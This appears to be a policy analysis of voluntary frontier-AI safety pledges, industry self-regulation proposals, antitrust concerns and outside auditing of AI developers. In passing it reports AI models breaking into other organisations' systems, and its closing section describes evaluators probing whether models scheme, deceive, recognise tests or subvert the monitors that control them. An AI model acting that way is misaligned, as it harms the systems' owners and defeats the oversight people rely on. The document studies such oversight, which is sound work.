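8. use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The opening section of the Seoul text restates the same eight promises almost item by item, so a score for the 2023 pledge is also partly a score for the Seoul pledge.

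*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

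The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, and Apple came last with 13. The ten companies that also signed in Seoul averaged about 63 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

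Some scores are too low and others too high. A firm with excellent but secret protection for its model weights would have scored zero for it, even though only the sixth commitment required public reporting and secrecy about security is sometimes sensible. Many of the 14 companies with full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images had no model that produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. They acknowledge that they can't show what companies would have done without the pledge, but they found that more than a year after most companies signed, outsiders could not confirm about half of what had been promised. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge, since nobody created a way to monitor it.

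### A shared promise to write first-party codes

The Seoul commitments are best seen as a joint promise to write first-party codes. The common text lists the topics a company should cover, but the company decides how much danger is too much. One signatory could set its biological-weapons threshold at meaningful help to a novice and another at meaningful help to a trained virologist. Both would have kept their promise, although the second could release models that the first would hold back. If the timber company had signed a similar pledge, it could still shrink its strip of trees from 30 metres to 5, as long as it published its reasons.

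Governments convened the summit, so one could also call the commitments fourth-party, though governments did not set the thresholds and the text gives them no right to inspect anything. Companies take governments' advice on thresholds "as appropriate". Even the US 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, a very soft government scheme, had a common numerical goal and figures on each firm's progress, and the Seoul commitments have neither. On Abbott and Snidal's triangle, the commitments would lie on the side between firms and states, much closer to the firms.

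There is a better case that they are an early second-party standard. Competitors in one industry agreed to the same list of requirements, which makes it easier for them to compare and criticise each other. The companies also promised to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that the largest American developers founded in 2023, publishes guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice. Wang and colleagues found that its six members averaged 74 percent on the 2023 commitments, against 41 percent for the other ten companies.

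That gap is weaker evidence of the association's effect than it looks. All six members were among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, and they include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write documents. The seventh company, Inflection AI, scored 37 percent, but one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from the effects of size and enthusiasm.

The larger objection is that nobody runs the scheme. A second-party standard needs an association that can write the rules, ask members for evidence and at least threaten to expel them. The Forum did not write the Seoul text, and at the end of 2024 fourteen of the twenty signatories were not members of it. When eight signatories failed to publish a framework, METR, academics and campaigners pointed this out, but none of them had any power over the companies. The commitments are currently closer to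 a shared list of topics for each company's framework to cover, though they could become the basis of a second-party standard if an association adopted them, set common thresholds and checked its members.

### The White House accord

The second pledge, the White House accord, came after a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, holds the text. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. Amazon and Microsoft had also done both, but did not sign the accord.

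The accord consists of about a page of text. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
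2. an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The accord's third layer is new because all six companies promise to bring in an outsider, whereas the Seoul text only required companies to explain whether outsiders took part. In other respects the accord requires less than the Seoul text. None of its four layers requires a company to set a threshold for intolerable risk or describes a point at which the company must stop.

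Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord formalises industry self-regulation as Washington's answer to the incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

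The accord is slightly closer than the Seoul commitments to being an early second-party standard. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* gives the same account. Six companies can agree on a common rule more easily than twenty. If the meetings produced one, and someone other than the company concerned checked compliance, the accord would have become a shared, externally checked standard, which the Seoul text never was. For now, each company sets its own internal standards.

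### What has a date and what does not

The September text contained no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force and whose chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

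| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks whether the company is keeping to the accord |

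The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are also due by the end of December.

The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because within weeks anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". But most of the deadlines are for preparatory steps, and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) points out that none applies to finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. The White House has also not defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, and it says the companies "will aim" to take the measures.

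Somewhat oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. It could therefore have an auditor under contract on January 1 but no agreed standard for the audit. That need not be a problem, because the auditor can spend January learning how the company works.

The government's role is still unsettled. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which gives the industry's association a part in the accord but not the job of checking companies. Trump also said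 at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If such a board could set rules or inspect companies, the arrangement would become partly fourth-party.

### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord does not define who qualifies to assess a company, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality checks on the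 assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would probably gain business if the accord required them. But her list of gaps is easy to check against the four layers, and it resembles distinctions that ISO drew long before anyone audited an AI model. Her remedy deserves more caution, because a rule that favoured accredited audit firms could exclude research groups that know far more about how models misbehave. She acknowledges that people who audit management controls and people who test what models can do have different skills, and that neither group can automatically assess everything. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows either, so a company could hire one without the other.

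The auditor's task is also narrower than it may sound. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a monitor to catch 60 percent of its models' attempts to break into outside systems, and the auditor finds that it does, the control is operating as intended even though it misses the other 40 percent. This is a compliance review. An adequacy review would assess whether 60 percent is enough, but the third layer doesn't require the company to commission one. The December announcement is looser, with auditors who are to "monitor model safety", which could cover either kind of review.

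### The two pledges side by side

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes and can change the rule** | A common outline; each company sets its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons | A common outline; each company sets its own internal standards, with meetings to develop shared ones |
| **Checks** | Nobody on behalf of the scheme; outsiders grade the documents unasked | An internal team, then an external auditor or evaluator |
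| **Chooses and pays the checker** | There is no checker | The company hires the auditor; the accord has no rules on payment or conflicts of interest |
| **Published** | A safety framework, reasons for changes and an account of any outside involvement | A roadmap for controls; audit reports go to a board committee |
| **After a failure** | The company should not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain; no penalty if it does | The internal team and board committee see that the company fixes the problem; no penalty if it does not |

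The two pledges have almost opposite gaps. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish thresholds, but nobody checks whether they keep to them. The White House accord commits companies to hiring an auditor but doesn't say how safe a model has to be. The six companies that signed both could close part of the gap by asking the new auditor to check them against their published frameworks, including the conditions for stopping. They would also have to publish the results, because under the four layers the auditor reports to the company's board committee and its findings need not be made public.

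## Is there an industry association standard for frontier AI?

No industry association both writes binding safety rules for frontier AI developers and checks compliance. The developers' main association, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes guidance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a second body that would set testing standards and certify auditors, but it is unclear from the reports who would have to join or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

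Suppose the timber association wanted to make a 30-metre strip along every stream its standard. It would need to write a common rule, make compliance a condition of membership, and measure the strips or at least ask for records. It would also need to be able to punish a member that cut too close, for instance by expelling it. Expulsion works only if membership is worth something, because a company that would sell just as many planks without the association's badge can leave.

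### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised safety research, technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum has published a good deal since then, but little of it resembles a rule. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a series of short briefs and four longer technical reports on how to carry out a safety framework, which cover capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. The closest to a common rule is a May 2025 brief on a core threshold for biology, which describes an "emerging industry consensus" about the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or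 stronger safeguards. The brief says "may", so each company decides whether these measures are needed.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. These conditions concern whether a safety process exists, so a developer without one would fail, but a company whose reviews had never delayed a release could still pass.

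Applicants must supply evidence on these points. Neither the membership page nor the annual report describes any later inspection. In March 2025, members agreed to tell each other about ways to bypass their models' safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. If one company discovers a prompt that gets its model to give weapons advice, it can warn the other five before somebody tries the prompt on their models. Sharing this information is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a company is following its own safety framework.

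The annual report mentions no disciplinary case either. Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety framework in February 2026 but apparently remained a member of the Forum. In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reported that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum. Anthropic had not broken a Forum rule, because the published criteria do not require members to keep any particular promise.

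It would also be awkward for the Forum to discipline anyone, because each of its six board members works for one of the six member companies. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, which pays for workshops and reports but would not cover much testing of frontier models. The US government plans to use the Forum as its channel to the signatories of the White House accord, but two of them, xAI and Nvidia, were not listed as Forum members at the end of 2025.

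### A federal watchdog, then a private plan

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger, a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three policy researchers for the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out the main terms. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

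Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive computing power and well-paid specialists. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator. It would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The story left open how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run and exactly what the SEC would do.

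Developers had a practical reason to like the idea. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. With a standing body and known tests, they would at least have known in advance what they had to pass. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who often disagree, all praised Hassabis's version.

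The federal plan stalled over the summer. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, puts more weight on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, since opposition from two such companies would have made it easier for officials who already had doubts to resist. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

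Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

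Several large companies are outside the group. Microsoft helped to found the Forum but is not one of the three reported planners. Meta belongs to the Forum, but Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia leads its own AI security alliance, which more than 30 companies had joined by late July. The three planners were not among them (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Meta and Nvidia nevertheless both signed the White House accord five days after the September report, so they evidently did not object to outside auditors as such.

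### What the new body would do

Apart from OpenAI's confirmation that the companies are working together, almost everything known about the Standards Authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Going by 李's summary of that report, it would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
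- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- approving independent auditors.

The last of these is accreditation in ISO's sense, which frontier AI currently lacks. It would help with a weakness of the White House accord, which lets a company hire any auditor it likes. Spelling out promises could matter even more. If the new body replaced the separate thresholds that companies set after Seoul with common ones, an auditor could audit every member against the same thresholds. These would still be a second-party standard, because the companies under audit would have helped to write them.

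The planners had not decided whether the body should also run tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some people in the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add more, but nobody had decided how to divide the work. Incident reporting may also overlap with government work. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration's AI task force told an official, Emil Michael, to set up its own reporting mechanisms.

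It was also unclear whom the standards would cover, because the new body would itself write the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models (those that anyone can download) were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The body could set the threshold so high that capable models go unexamined, or so low that three large companies impose costs on smaller rivals that had no say in the rules.

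The list of possible leaders raises a smaller question about independence. The working group reportedly discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, among others for senior posts, and Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, as a possible scientific adviser. Some of them had not yet heard from the group. METR reviews frontier developers' safety work, so if Barnes took the role while still running METR, she would be advising a body that decides which evaluators are good enough, including her own. But few people know more about testing frontier models, and any such body will struggle to find expert advisers without such ties.

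OpenAI also supports a separate effort called Appia, which is meant to turn international standards into detailed criteria that third parties can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a way to produce evidence that different organisations can reuse. Appia would give assessors specifications, but it would not by itself require developers to be assessed.

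### Why FINRA has power over brokers

FINRA is an odd model for a body without government oversight, because nearly all its power comes from law. Thomas explains that since 1934 the SEC has governed financial markets partly through self-regulatory organisations, which write and enforce rules for their own industry under its supervision. Companies that want to sell shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but brokerage firms and their registered representatives must belong to FINRA to trade securities.

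FINRA writes the detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the treatment of customers. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the public has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse it in that time. A major rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. Both routes are much faster than an act of Congress, and Thomas thinks this speed would suit AI, where a test can become useless within a year.

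FINRA also examines firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it from the business permanently. A banned broker can't avoid the ban by joining another association. A firm that disagrees with a decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
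|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis in law** | Federal statute | None | None |
| **Membership** | Compulsory for brokerage firms | By choice, for companies that meet the criteria | Undecided |
| **Government control of the rules** | The SEC can approve, reject or reverse them | None | None planned |
| **Checks on members** | Monitoring, examinations and investigations | Evidence from applicants; no later checks described | Approved auditors; its own tests under discussion |
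| **Sanctions** | Fines, repayment, suspension and bans | None described | Not set out |
| **Money** | A budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees | Revenue of $3 million | Not reported |

The gap in the last row disappears when measured per member. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so its budget is at most about $430,000 per firm, while the Forum's revenue is $500,000 for each of its six members. But many brokerages are small family businesses, and the Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world. The Forum's members could fund a regulator the size of FINRA, but no law requires them to.

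So far, the plan for the Standards Authority shares some of FINRA's functions and its idea of an industry writing its own rules, but has none of the three legal features that make brokers obey. Hassabis's original proposal was closer to FINRA because it included federal oversight and eventually made testing a condition of release. Thomas would go further and have Congress create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join the Forum, which the agency would recognise as the industry's regulator. If a model scored above a set level on a biological-risk test, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer.

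### Should developers regulate each other?

The main argument for self-regulation is that developers know things a government doesn't. Details of training data and internal tests are secret or known only to the people who did the work, and a public agency cannot easily match their salaries. An industry body could hire them or borrow them from its members. It could also ease the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise, but only if every developer joins. If Meta or a Chinese developer stays out, a member that delays a model by 30 days still loses that time to a competitor.

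The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three writers including two who held senior AI posts in US government agencies, gives conditional support. It accepts that developers have trouble coordinating and says a regulator modelled on FINRA, under the SEC's supervision, might be a sensible remedy. It is more concerned with how the regulator would be designed, starting with its funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies lost the public's trust by giving generous ratings. An AI tester that depends on developers' fees could face the same temptation. The article therefore proposes separating three jobs. Only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be separate from both.

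This is a sensible division, but the September plan appears to combine at least two of the jobs, because the same body would write standards and approve the people who check compliance. The article also assumed a body with a federal supervisor, and some of the problems it identifies become harder without one. A tester can examine only what it is allowed to see, and developers currently decide on access release by release. A tester that holds early versions of every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The article also points out that there is no settled science of frontier testing, so a body could certify a model that then changes in use, or rely on a benchmark that no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one.

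FINRA's history supports both sides. Thomas mentions a 1994 scandal in which Nasdaq dealers were found to be avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. Bernie Madoff's fraud later prompted FINRA to create an office for whistleblowers. Thomas reads these cases as evidence that a supervised system can learn from its failures. They are also evidence that an industry regulator can miss serious misconduct by its own members, and a government agency had to force the reform after the 1994 scandal. Thomas argues that watching perhaps a dozen AI developers would be easier than watching thousands of brokers, though he accepts that each developer would have far more political influence.

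Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, supports guardrails but disputes who should write them. He accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with all three planners, so it has an interest in who writes the guardrails, but the September reports describe no protection for companies in its position. One person involved with the Forum told The Information, more cynically, that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

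The public is not represented either. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in private, and cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. By contrast, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that AI founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed the White House's preference for self-policing. An association could give outsiders a majority on its board, as FINRA does, without waiting for a law, but the planners have not said whether theirs will.

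### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and a safety standard can have that effect. If every member of the timber association leaves 30-metre strips uncut to protect salmon, they will cut less wood in total and the price of planks may rise. A builder might suspect that protecting salmon was an excuse to raise prices. An agreement to hold AI models back for testing similarly delays products that customers would have paid for.

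The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. White describes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* how other developers had backed Amodei's call a few days earlier. The suit is about those statements, and a standards body would involve much closer cooperation.

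Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. A common form for reporting incidents hardly affects what a company can sell, so there is little reason to delay it. A joint decision about when to release models affects the whole market, and a company's lawyers would reasonably want permission first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

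Congress put FINRA's structure into law, which, as Thomas explains, lets rival brokers agree on standards of conduct without antitrust liability. A private Standards Authority would not have that protection, and would need it most when enforcing its standards. Guidance from regulators might be enough to protect companies that share incident reports or agree on what an auditor should know. It would give much weaker protection to a rule that kept non-members' models off the market, the way FINRA's membership requirement keeps out unregistered brokers.

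## Does outside checking of frontier AI amount to certification?

Outside checking of frontier AI does not yet amount to certification. Outsiders test models before release, review what developers write about risk and, since the autumn of 2026, work inside two of the companies. None certifies that a model is safe enough by a standard that someone other than the developer wrote. The checks differ a good deal in how much the checker can see, and the closest ones have produced conclusions less favourable than the developer's own.

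### Testing before release

The most limited check is a test of a nearly finished model. The developer gives an outside group temporary access to run its own tests, then describes some of the results in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested how long the model could work by itself, whether it schemed or deceived, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems.

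In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. They received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the final release candidates. OpenAI said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", and it decides what is relevant.

Outside tests are also a minority of the evaluations that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68 percent of them internally. Others ran the rest, about two per card, and some outside evaluators get money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

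A test of the final model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company uses its models internally long before it releases them, so a misaligned model could do damage before any outsider examines it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by prompting a model, and models can sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do more work inside companies, but its main example is a good one. No test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development.

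Government testers have similar limits, though they have more influence. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The institute has built one of the largest evaluation teams in the world since November 2023, but when the British government founded it, the government said the goal was not to designate any system as safe. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests some frontier models. In government testing, a fourth party measures what a model can do, but no fourth-party rule sets a published score above which the company must hold the model back. Still, OpenAI changed its Sol model when the US government asked, which no private evaluator could have counted on.

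### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

Unlike testers, who study a model, reviewers study the company. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish reviews of whether a developer complies with its own framework from reviews of whether the framework and its implementation are adequate.

A hypothetical developer promises in its framework that, before it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will train the model to refuse at least 90 percent of 500 dangerous test questions. The compliance reviewer passes the developer after finding in the records that it ran the test on time, that the model refused 470 questions (94 percent), and that the right person signed the release.

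The adequacy reviewer looks at the 30 questions that the model answered. A real user can rephrase a question as often as she likes. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. Attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that blocks one version of a question will often block the next. The developer might also ban the account after a few tries, but the framework doesn't require it to. The reviewer concludes that the rule would not stop a patient attacker, so the developer fails even though it kept its promises.

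The opposite can happen as well. Anthropic's three-day delay in its tests broke its own rule but probably made nobody less safe.

Homewood and colleagues work out practical details only for compliance reviews. They compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, consultants, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and keep information confidential, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR understand the models but, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore like the idea of an accounting firm subcontracting to an evaluator. This costs more than using a single reviewer and can make it unclear who is responsible if the review is wrong.

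They also sort the evidence into four kinds. Imagine that the reviewer wants to know whether a company really tests for biological risk before each release:

- Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart or board minutes, would show that somebody is in charge of the tests.
- Procedural evidence would include the written procedure and the email approving the latest result.
- Operational evidence would come from interviewing the testers or watching them work.
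- Technical evidence would include the test results and system logs, and the reviewer might run some tests herself.

Each kind of access helps the reviewer learn what happened, but most also expose her to more of the developer's secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so a developer's worries about access may be justified. In interviews, employees may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs or hold shares that would lose value after a bad review.

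The reviewer then has to turn a promise into something she can grade. She might mark each promise in the framework as met, partly met or not met, which takes little work but leaves a lot to her judgement when the promise is vague. She could also break the promise down into controls. In one mock example, a developer has to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection and answers yes or no. Alternatively, she could grade each process on a maturity scale from one to five, usually with three as the target. Controls are the easiest of these to check, but a company could hold every meeting and still have a safety case that is out of date.

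Homewood and colleagues list four options for how much to publish about a review: nothing, the fact that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned fixes. The second option has a precedent in nuclear power, where the findings of peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators are confidential but a plant may disclose that it had one.

The "minimalist" package described by Homewood and colleagues combines the least demanding option on each point. An accounting firm reads organisation charts and other high-level documents and grades the framework as it stands. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found. They think leading developers could manage this, or something more ambitious, for a first review. It might be useful practice for the company, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it, even though the company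 could truthfully describe its framework as "independently reviewed".

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to judging adequacy than the company's yearly check of procedures does, and they can affect what it tells the public. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

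### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company.

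METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Two METR reports from 5 November illustrate how redaction works. In the first, a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other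 AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to rivals. But readers still have to trust someone else about facts they cannot see. Relying on METR is better than relying on Anthropic, because METR does not sell the model. It would be better still if another expert could look at the same evidence and disagree, especially as METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

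OpenAI started by describing the assessments it wanted. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of the work, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts:

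- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will look at whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning.
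- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
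- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Goodfire's role is hard to call independent assessment, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. If OpenAI directs what Goodfire does, the work would count under ISO's test of control as a first-party check by an outside supplier, though it could still make the models safer.

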